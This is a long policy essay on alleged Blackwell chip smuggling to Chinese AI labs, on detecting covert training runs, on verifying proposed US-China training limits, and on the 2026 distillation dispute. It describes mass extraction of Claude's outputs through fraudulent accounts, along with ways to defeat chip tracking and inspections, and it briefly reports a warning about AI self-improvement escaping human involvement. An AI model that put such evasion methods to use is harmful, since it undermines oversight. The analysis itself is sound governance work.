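In December 2025 The Information, a technology publication, cited six unnamed people in reporting that DeepSeek was training its next model on several thousand smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* summarises their account, in which Nvidia or its partners installed and tested the chips in Southeast Asian data centres, where the sales were legal. Dealers then reportedly took the servers apart, got them through customs under false pretences and reassembled them in China. They preferred servers with eight chips, which are easier to move.

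Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom data centers" and that this kind of smuggling "seems far-fetched." PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) quotes the reply and adds that DeepSeek denied using Blackwells, but gives no source for the denial.

On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips. In Arab News's version of the story, the official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia and that the company was expected to remove technical signs that it had used them. The official also thought DeepSeek had probably copied abilities from American models through distillation, but would not say how the government knew any of this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

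DeepSeek did not answer Reuters. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the "expansive use of export controls" but did not address the accusation. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the next day that the ministry was not aware of the circumstances, according to *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* in The Telegraph India.

### What an outsider can see

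Satellites are good at finding large buildings, and heat can show that a site is running. Since 2025 Epoch AI has kept a public database of big AI data centres, estimating their power capacity from permits and satellite images, partly by looking at the cooling equipment outside. But images do not identify the chips inside or the customer using them, or show whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions.

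Electricity records could reveal more, because the thousands of chips in a training run work in step and their power demand rises and falls together, unlike in ordinary computing. But a foreign government would need very frequent readings from inside the site or the local grid to see this pattern, and would normally have to steal them.

DeepSeek's run was also small. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 study by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, estimates that the larger version of V4 needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that comes to about 5 megawatts, less than half a percent of the capacity of the New Carlisle data centre. Someone monitoring only the size and power use of China's data centres would have had no reason to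 notice the run.

Supply records are better for measuring the whole trade than for finding one buyer. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis conclude from their data that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that Epoch AI estimates about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination. If that estimate is right, an investigator could trace 99 percent of those chips and still miss a cluster the size of DeepSeek's.

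Investigators can sometimes use documents to trace a particular machine. Bloomberg reporters used loan filings and a serial number to trace a rack of Blackwell chips to a data centre in Shanghai, but could not establish how it got there, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Smugglers can also falsify serial numbers. The researcher Gregory Allen, testifying to Congress in 2025, cited an investigation which found that smugglers who had been warned of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already sent to China onto other servers to show the inspectors.

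An American supplier may also learn about a foreign project by helping with it. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, cited records of Nvidia's technical help with R1, for which DeepSeek had used the older H800 chip (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026)). DeepSeek let Nvidia see less of V4. It gave Huawei, a Chinese chipmaker, an early version of the model to prepare for, but did not give Nvidia one.

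Informants and intercepted messages can reveal who ordered the chips, what they are for and what the developer plans to do next, none of which can be learned from buildings and invoices. They are also harder to check, because an informant may be a competitor or a disappointed dealer, and a person in an intercepted conversation may be boasting. The official's remark that DeepSeek would remove signs of the Blackwells concerned a plan, which no satellite could have photographed. The remark suggests that the government had a human source or an intercept, although an analyst might have just assumed that DeepSeek would hide the evidence.

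### A trace in the published weights

DePue's study supplied the first published technical evidence. Before training begins, a program fills a model with random-looking starting values generated from a single number, the seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence. The chip divides this work among its processing cores, and the number of cores affects where each value goes in the model. Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132 cores, while Blackwells have 148 or 152.

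Training changes the weights but leaves a faint trace of the starting values. DePue regenerated those values for different seeds and core layouts, and looked for a set that still resembled the published weights. The search covered about 6 trillion combinations, so luck alone should have produced a best match about 8 standard deviations above chance. Both versions of V4 matched Blackwells, as did four models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. The strongest match for each of these six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above chance. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed the hardware.

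The trace identifies only the chips that produced the starting values. The study does not rule out that DeepSeek used Blackwells for that step and other chips for the months of training, though that would be odd. It also does not show where the chips were. Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwells in Malaysia and elsewhere, so a match does not prove smuggling. DePue's evidence therefore supports what the official said about the chips but not about Inner Mongolia.

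It also fits The Information's account only in part. The smaller V4 model matched the type of Blackwell that Nvidia sells in eight-chip servers. The larger model matched a type that Nvidia mostly sells in 72-chip racks, which are much harder to move through customs in pieces. DeepSeek may have had more than one source of chips, or rented some of them abroad.

If DeepSeek did try to remove the signs, it missed this one. Other developers can now avoid the same mistake by generating the starting values on an older chip or by keeping their weights private.

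### Proof and the loss of a source

A government faces the same difficulty with its intelligence. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), a study of secret nuclear programmes, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that states often want to reveal what they know about other states' violations but hold back to protect their sources.

Suppose a secret source gives a government a 0.6 chance of detecting any future covert run. Without public proof, the government has little support for punishing anyone, so the chance that it responds to a run it detects is 0.3. A developer then faces a 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 chance of punishment. If the government publishes its evidence, it wins support and the chance of a response rises to 0.8, but developers find and stop the leak, and the chance of detection drops to 0.2. The chance of punishment falls slightly, to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If a second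 source kept the chance of detection at 0.3, the chance of punishment would be 0.24 and publishing would be worthwhile.

The February statement was a compromise between showing evidence and protecting sources. DeepSeek already knew which chips it had used, so naming a region could be enough to show the company that Washington was well informed, but it could also help DeepSeek work out who had talked. Everyone else had to take an anonymous official's word for it, including the Southeast Asian governments whose cooperation the United States needs to stop the smuggling. Governments have reason to be wary of such claims, because in 2003 Colin Powell, then secretary of state, played intercepted Iraqi conversations to the United Nations Security Council as evidence of weapons programmes that Saddam had already dismantled.

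Carnegie and Carson's solution is to share intelligence with an international organisation that can act on it without publishing it. They find that after the IAEA improved its ability to protect this intelligence, governments shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. No organisation plays this role for AI.

Private investigators can help by finding their own evidence, as Mandiant did with the Chinese army's hackers in 2013. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, had accused Moonshot of using banned chips, citing American intelligence. DePue's results fit both that accusation and the one against DeepSeek, and the government did not have to reveal anything. These results should make the government's next accusation of this kind easier to believe.

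Nvidia changed its position too. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had long denied this. He blamed a supply chain that was too complicated to track, and said the chips went astray with "our customers' customers' customer." His admission doesn't show where DeepSeek got its chips, but it leaves little reason to trust Nvidia's earlier doubts. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in June 2025, six months before it called the phantom data centres far-fetched. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), it stopped after some of its attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. Huang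 said Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

### The penalty that did not come

The obvious penalty for DeepSeek was being added to the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist. American suppliers need a licence to sell to any company on it, and the department rarely grants one. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but by June 2026 the administration had not listed them because it did not want to increase tensions with Beijing (Stan 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). In December 2025, the month of The Information's report, President Trump even agreed to let Chinese companies buy the H200, Nvidia's next most powerful chip.

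By 12 November 2026 the department had added no company to the list for over a year, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to The Straits Times' *Trump’s commerce chief Lutnick criticised over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*. Huang resigned that day over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. He says he does not believe she was a spy. Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of advanced Nvidia chips since June 2024, and the government had been investigating the company since 2024.

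Within days, the government began to require licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. On 23 November, hours after Nvidia reinstated Huang, the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List with six other companies, including a Singapore unit of the Chinese company Alibaba (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*) but not DeepSeek.

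This record makes a threat of punishment less believable to a Chinese developer. The United States had concluded that DeepSeek was using banned chips, said so publicly, and left it off the blacklist for fear of Beijing's reaction. That fear would be at least as strong if the threat concerned a secret training run by the Chinese state. Washington finally acted during a scandal at Nvidia, and mainly against intermediaries, so a dealer in Singapore or Malaysia now has more reason to fear American penalties than DeepSeek does.

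Other developers do not seem to have taken the February accusation as a warning. Between June and October 2026, MiniMax, Moonshot and Ant Group all released their first models with clear Blackwell traces. They may have made their plans earlier or rented the chips legally, so this is weak evidence of defiance. But the releases fit Carnegie and Carson's argument in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that publicising violations can do harm, because other states may conclude that cheating is common and start to cheat themselves.

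Congress could make a response less dependent on current politics by setting a deadline. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill to force a blacklisting decision within 30 days, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Officials could still decide not to list anyone, but they would have to defend that decision.

Threats to cut off chips have become more believable because Washington has tightened the supply. Data centres abroad also need an American licence to rent Chinese clients computing power above a certain threshold. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told the news agency AFP that the measures, together with American companies' efforts to prevent distillation, amounted to a short-term "total lockdown" (The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*). The measures are a form of denial and offer little assurance, because companies that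 rented chips legally lose access along with those that bought smuggled ones.

Later runs may be harder to detect. Executives at the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent expect Chinese developers to rely increasingly on domestic chips. Nvidia would have no sales records for a run on Huawei's chips, and export controls would give Washington less leverage.

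## Proposed agreements to limit training and how they would be verified

Governments could agree to let each other inspect their training runs instead of trying to monitor them from outside. Any such agreement needs a response to cheating, and its drafters must decide how much of that response to specify. Two recent designs, one that would require governments to declare large training runs and one that would ban them, handle this differently.

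### A duty to declare

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an agreement between the United States and China. Either country could train models of any size, but hiding a run would violate the agreement. Each would have to declare in advance any run above a set amount of computation and let monitors follow it. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run by both governments would compare these records with inventories of chips and ask for access to a site if it found a discrepancy.

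The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Daley leaves the consequences for them to decide and gives only two examples, closer inspection and the suspension of access to each other's markets. A government that signed would therefore know the penalty for cheating, which it would not know under declaratory deterrence.

This agreement would give each country warning of what the other was doing without restraining either. Daley thinks it is plausible only if neither country expects a short lead to become permanent. If a lead could be decisive, the leading country would lose by revealing its progress, so it would have no reason to sign.

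### A ban on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which could take decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented it at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Their team at MIRI had published a full draft agreement under the same title in November 2025.

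Nobody can predict which training run would produce superintelligence, so the draft limits computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover runs of a size that companies have already done.

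Under the draft, the coalition would treat any unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This rule provides the measurable red line that MIRI found missing from MAIM, but it would also forbid many harmless models. A technical body would check compliance under an executive council initially made up of the United States and China, and both countries would keep using their own intelligence services.

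In the conference report, Scher and colleagues write that members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then escalate to "other means at their disposal." The full draft explicitly lists sabotage by hacking, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware as last resorts. It explains that similar agreements often leave such threats implicit, but that clarity about the consequences makes deterrence more effective.

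Even so, a violator could not be sure what would happen, because the draft permits members to act on credible evidence but does not oblige them to, and its list of actions is open-ended. The draft still offers more assurance than most threats, because an attacking government would have to state publicly what would end its attack, could not use it to seize territory or change a regime, and would have to stop once the coalition confirmed that the danger had passed. If the council judged an attack unnecessary or disproportionate, it could penalise the attacker. An earlier version, *Article XII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, also required the council to report its reviews to all the members.

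The draft extends the same threat to countries that never signed. A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and could still be attacked if it began a forbidden project.

The procedure is weakest against China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. The council needs its members' unanimous consent to order a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) or to find that someone has broken the rules, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The other could take the refusal as a sign of guilt and act alone, but it would be relying on its own intelligence, much as it does today.

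### Counting chips and checking their work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that a country's declarations are true and checking that it is not also using chips in undeclared ways. The MIRI draft shows how inspectors might begin.

Each government would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' locations, types and, where possible, serial numbers, and the government would update it every 90 days. Investigators would compare the register with manufacturers' sales records and track new chips from the factory. Governments would give 14 days' notice before any chip moved, and a broken chip would stay on the register until officials certified that it had been destroyed.

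Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because a developer may be able to spread one run across many sites. The chip supply chain is also narrow, since only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. However, China is building its own supply chain.

The registered chips would have to be at declared sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a shared building and use them remotely. The draft's timetable allows one day to find clusters of more than 10,000 H100s, ten days for those above 1,000, 100 days for those above 100, and two years for the rest.

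Inspectors would count the chips, set up cameras and measure power use and network traffic. If the council approved a challenge inspection, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search anyone who left in the meantime. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

Chips with the right security features could also log what they run and prove roughly where they are. Servers in known places would check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip would sign with a secret key. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. For older chips, inspectors could attach devices that measure the chips' power use or read the data passing between them.

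Inspectors would still have to establish what the chips had been doing, and one method is to account for their time. On the draft's assumptions, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days, the work of 11,700 H100s for one day. A site with 1,000 H100s has 30,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how it used more than 18,300 of them, or 61 percent, too few remain for a forbidden run. But if a developer could spread the run over three months, the site would have 90,000 chip-days, and inspectors would have to confirm the use of 87 percent of them. If ten such sites could share a run, inspectors would have to confirm the use of 96 percent of their combined chip-days even in a single month.

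Inspectors could check the accounts by re-running some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and comparing the results. A small sample could be enough. If 5 percent of a developer's entries were false and re-running always exposed a false one, checking 50 random entries would catch at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. The assumption that re-running always works is the weak point. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such a test among the unsolved research problems.

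It may be easier to make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still run existing models, but the groups could not work together efficiently on a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the site but would not have to read any code.

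None of these measures would find a site that the government left off the register, but its workers would know about it. The draft would protect whistleblowers and their families from retaliation and offer them asylum. It would not pay them, because governments might see that as rewarding citizens for betraying their own country.

### What inspectors could use now

Inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes could begin almost immediately. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that most other verification methods needed years of research. They were most optimistic about attaching a secure processor to existing chips. Engineers could probably design and test one version of this processor in less than two years.

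Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think that each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, but that states could probably get around the first three, which are technical, until there is substantial progress on them.

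Several imperfect layers of verification can together make detection likely. Suppose each has a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret run, independently of the others. Three layers would then have about a 66 percent chance of exposing it (1 − 0.7³), and six would have an 88 percent chance. But the three layers available now are not fully independent, because they all rely partly on people who know about the project. A government that staffed the project with a few loyal people would weaken all three.

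The technical layers have other gaps. Governments have yet to build computer clusters that rivals would both trust for re-running work, and neither side will readily trust security features in chips made by the other's companies. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their findings do not show that anyone could police a limit of 16 chips. According to the draft, clusters of 10,000 H100s would probably be fairly easy to find, but it is unclear whether clusters of 1,000 would be, and those below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

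A fixed limit also weakens over time as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 37 chips could do in three years' time what now takes 1,000. They would therefore also ban research into more efficient training, although that research is much harder to monitor than a data centre.

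Finally, a limit on training does not cover what existing models can do. In 2025 the draft said that these models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the development of superintelligence much. By November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute had warned that AI companies increasingly used AI to build their next models, and that self-improvement without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months," according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Inspectors would therefore need to know what work models were doing as well as whether anyone was training a new one. The draft acknowledges uncertainty about how hard this would be.

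### What verification adds to a threat

Verification can make a threat more effective without changing its wording. It raises the chance of detecting a secret training run, may reveal the run early enough to stop it, and lets a country prove that it has kept to the rules.

The table applies the condition for deterrence, adding the benefits of verification one at a time to show how much each matters. It uses the same invented numbers as before: a gain of 10, a penalty of 40, a 0.7 chance of attribution, a 0.5 chance of a response and a 5 percent risk of mistaken punishment. It also assumes that without an agreement, the chance of detection is 0.3 and others discover a run only after it ends.

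| | Expected loss if it cheats | Expected loss if it complies | Loss added by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No agreement** | 4.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| **Detection rises to 0.6** | 8.4 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| **Detection also comes in time to stop the run** | 10.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| **Risk of mistaken punishment also falls to 1 percent** | 10.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 |

The added loss exceeds the gain of 10 only in the last row, so in this example the threat deters only with all three improvements. Clearing the innocent contributes least here, but it would matter more if the defender tended to attack on suspicion. Verification might also make a response more likely, since allies would accept a joint inspectorate's evidence more readily than an anonymous official's word.

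A country could gain more by cheating on a ban than on Daley's agreement. Daley's agreement would let it carry out the same run openly, so hiding the run gains it only secrecy. If secrecy is worth 3, and the other numbers stay as in the last row, a 23 percent chance of detection is enough to deter. Under a ban, a country that cheats could be the only one still advancing. If that is worth 30, even certain detection adds an expected loss of only 24.1, so the threat fails. A ban therefore needs a much more reliable or severe response than a duty to declare, which may help explain why the MIRI draft mentions military force.

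Early warning is the hardest of the three benefits to secure. On the draft's figures, 10,000 H100s would pass the forbidden threshold in about 28 hours, while an accused government has 36 hours just to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The low threshold leaves some margin. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the largest runs of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take the same chips 12 days. Even then, the council would have to work very quickly.

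Hardware could make the response faster and more certain. The draft suggests that the United States and China could install switches in their chip clusters that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. A country that cheated could then expect to lose its project, but a government could also use the switch to coerce a rival that had done nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties have to approve the use of enforcement tools of this kind. If the accused country were one of those parties, it could protect itself by refusing.

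### When better monitoring is better spying

Governments may reject verification because it can reveal more than whether they are complying. To check that a run stayed within a limit, an inspector may need to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and what they are running. An army or intelligence agency may use the same chips. Daley draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that shows compliance can also expose weaknesses for a rival to exploit in a war.

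Verification exposes more secrets for some weapons than for others. Satellites can count missile silos without revealing much else. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors must enter a factory full of trade secrets to find out which. Daley places data centres between the two, because they are easy to see but it is hard to tell what they are being used for.

More powerful analysis can help an inspector detect a forbidden training run, but it can also extract secrets from records that look harmless. Reports of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. The inspected government must also worry about what future AI will find in data its rival stores now. It therefore offers less access, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying and more inclined to demand access.

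Better analysis can shrink the room for agreement. Suppose the inspecting country needs at least 5 units of access to feel safe, and the inspected country will tolerate up to 7. They can settle anywhere between 5 and 7. Better analysis then extracts 25 percent more evidence of compliance from each unit of access, but twice as many secrets. The inspecting country then needs only 4 units, but the inspected country will accept only 3.5, so no agreement is possible. If the secrets had also grown by only 25 percent, the inspected country would have accepted up to 5.6 units and they could still have agreed. Daley does not estimate which effect is larger in practice, so the argument shows that better analysis could prevent agreement, not that it generally would.

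Opponents of an agreement can also exploit the remaining doubt. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers were based on how much doubt each government would accept, not on a seismologist's calculation. Opponents could cite any conceivable way of concealing a test as proof that a ban was unverifiable. The treaty that the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

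Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is for monitoring equipment to separate evidence of compliance from all other information. The inspected country should also be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state. Daley also proposes that a panel trusted by both sides test claims about how a country might cheat, so that politicians cannot keep inventing new objections. Joint technical trials could begin before any negotiation. Similar work for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty took scientists two decades, which would be far too long for AI.

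Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could demand copies of partly trained models and would pass everything it learned to the US and Chinese governments without filtering it. The ban would keep the inspected models small, so a leak would do much less harm than under Daley's agreement, where inspectors would be monitoring the most valuable training runs in the world.

### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

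Governments have so far discussed much weaker agreements. On 9 November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron brought together governments, AI companies and researchers for a meeting that produced the Paris Call. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose known risks, allow independent tests and provide ways to shut their models down. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on liability for large-scale harm.

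Macron described one aim as "holding those who develop models accountable," as quoted in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). But the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). None of the reported commitments limits training. Liability rules could make a company pay for damage, but they would not punish a government for a secret training run. The whistleblower channels could still help expose a secret run.

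On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. It does not mention any response to a country or company that violates these principles. Negotiators could add one before the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, where, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, Burnham hopes to secure agreement.

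They would also have to persuade the United States, because neither Daley's agreement nor the MIRI ban could work without it. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

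## American and Chinese warnings over the copying of AI models in 2026

While governments discussed agreements, the United States and China were already exchanging threats over distillation. From April 2026, American officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale and promised to act, and Beijing promised to respond if they did. This exchange is the closest real test of declaratory deterrence against the taking of AI capabilities, although the accusations did not concern stolen weights.

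### Copying the answers, not the file

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes an early example of distillation at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In 2024 researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The companies that Washington accused in 2026 had allegedly done something similar with millions of questions.

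The law treats distillation differently from the theft of weights. A thief usually has to break into a computer to get the weights, and the weights may qualify as a trade secret. Tiwari (2026) writes in *Learning or Extraction?* that distillation is "not obviously illegal." American copyright requires a human author, so it doesn't protect a model's answers, and the answers are not secret because the company sells them to its customers. The big American AI companies' contracts forbid customers to train competing models on the answers, but a contract binds only the customer who agreed to it, and a developer can buy the answers from someone else.

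The most helpful precedent for the American companies is a 2024 federal appeals court ruling on insurance quotes. A firm's competitors had hired a hacker to collect 43 million quotes from its public website, and the court affirmed that this was improper even though any visitor could look up a quote. Courts would have to extend that reasoning considerably to cover a developer who pays for access and stays within the usage limits.

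Distillation is easier to detect than theft because every question the copier asks passes through the American company's servers, which gives the company a record of the copying. The company still has to tell the copier's questions from those of ordinary customers and work out who is behind the accounts. It has no record of the copying if the copier buys logs of other people's conversations with the model, a practice described in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

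Distillation also gains a developer less than stealing the weights, which gives a thief the whole model at once. Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote in a memorandum quoted by Asia Times that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original." The developer still needs chips for training and has to resume copying whenever a better American model appears. Copying on this scale can go on for months, so a defender has time to interrupt it.

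A threat against distillation therefore has advantages over one against weight theft in detection and timing, but it has a weaker legal basis.

### From "accountable" to "on the table"

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Commercial intermediaries supplied the access, and one of them ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' questions with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns against their models that month.

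Congress and the White House responded in April. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act reached the House of Representatives on 15 April, The Next Web reports, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. On 23 April Kratsios signed the memorandum, known as NSTM-4. In it he promised to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them, and explore "a range of measures to hold foreign actors accountable" (quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026). He named no penalty and, as Defense One (2026) notes, no company. His post on X was firmer but no more specific: "We will be taking action to protect American innovation" (quoted by MeriTalk). The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about the three companies, and sent Beijing a formal message.

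This was declaratory deterrence in nearly pure form. The red line was "industrial-scale" distillation, for which nobody gave a number.

The warnings became more pointed in July. At talks in Chengdu, Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some of the copying could amount to theft of intellectual property. Kratsios then publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, a new model that had attracted attention for its coding ability. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that its gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. On 23 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that when covert, industrial-scale distillation became theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table." NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models* gives the full statement. The administration had earlier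 declined to add DeepSeek to the Entity List, a trade blacklist.

Bessent made the penalty clearer but not what conduct would trigger it. American law does not settle when distillation becomes theft, so Chinese companies could not tell which practices they had to stop. By November, some Chinese developers had asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. Their question is a small sign that they had noticed the threat but did not understand what it covered.

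On 8 September three American agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness." They advised American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they learned and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers to make the data less useful. This advice was all denial, and the agencies did not repeat Bessent's threat.

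The advisory has at least one odd date. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but Anthropic released that model only at the end of September 2025. Although this does not refute the rest of the list, it helps a government that calls the whole accusation baseless.

### Beijing's counter-threats

The Chinese commerce ministry answered Bessent on 27 July by promising "all necessary measures" against any action that substantively harmed Chinese interests. Responding to the advisory on 9 September, a ministry spokesperson said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States suppressed Chinese AI companies under the pretext of targeting distillation, as translated in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

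These warnings were also declaratory deterrence, aimed at the American government. The ministry did not say how it would respond, but its red line was easier to recognise than Bessent's. A government knows whether it has imposed sanctions, while a company may be unsure whether it has distilled too much.

The ministry also denied that there was anything to punish. In the statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), it called distillation a neutral technique and accused Washington of double standards because American companies distil Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines generated early training data with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The cases differ somewhat because many Chinese developers publish their weights for others to use, whereas American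 companies restrict access to theirs. The ministry also objected to those restrictions and said that American security agencies were endorsing unfair terms in private contracts.

Fear of Beijing's reaction had already kept DeepSeek off the US blacklist in June, before either Chinese warning, so the lack of US sanctions over distillation by the autumn does not show that the Chinese threat was the more successful one. A meeting between Trump and Xi was approaching, as Collins notes in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (2026). As with Iraq in 1991, the target feared the response before anyone threatened it. China had already restricted exports of critical minerals, and the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths. Beijing's warnings could be vague because Washington had a good idea of what the countermeasures might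 be.

### September to December

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In mid-October the administration had still not put any company on the Entity List for distillation, as CTB with Zhou Zhou observed in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). The late November listings resulted from the scandal over Nvidia's chips, not distillation.

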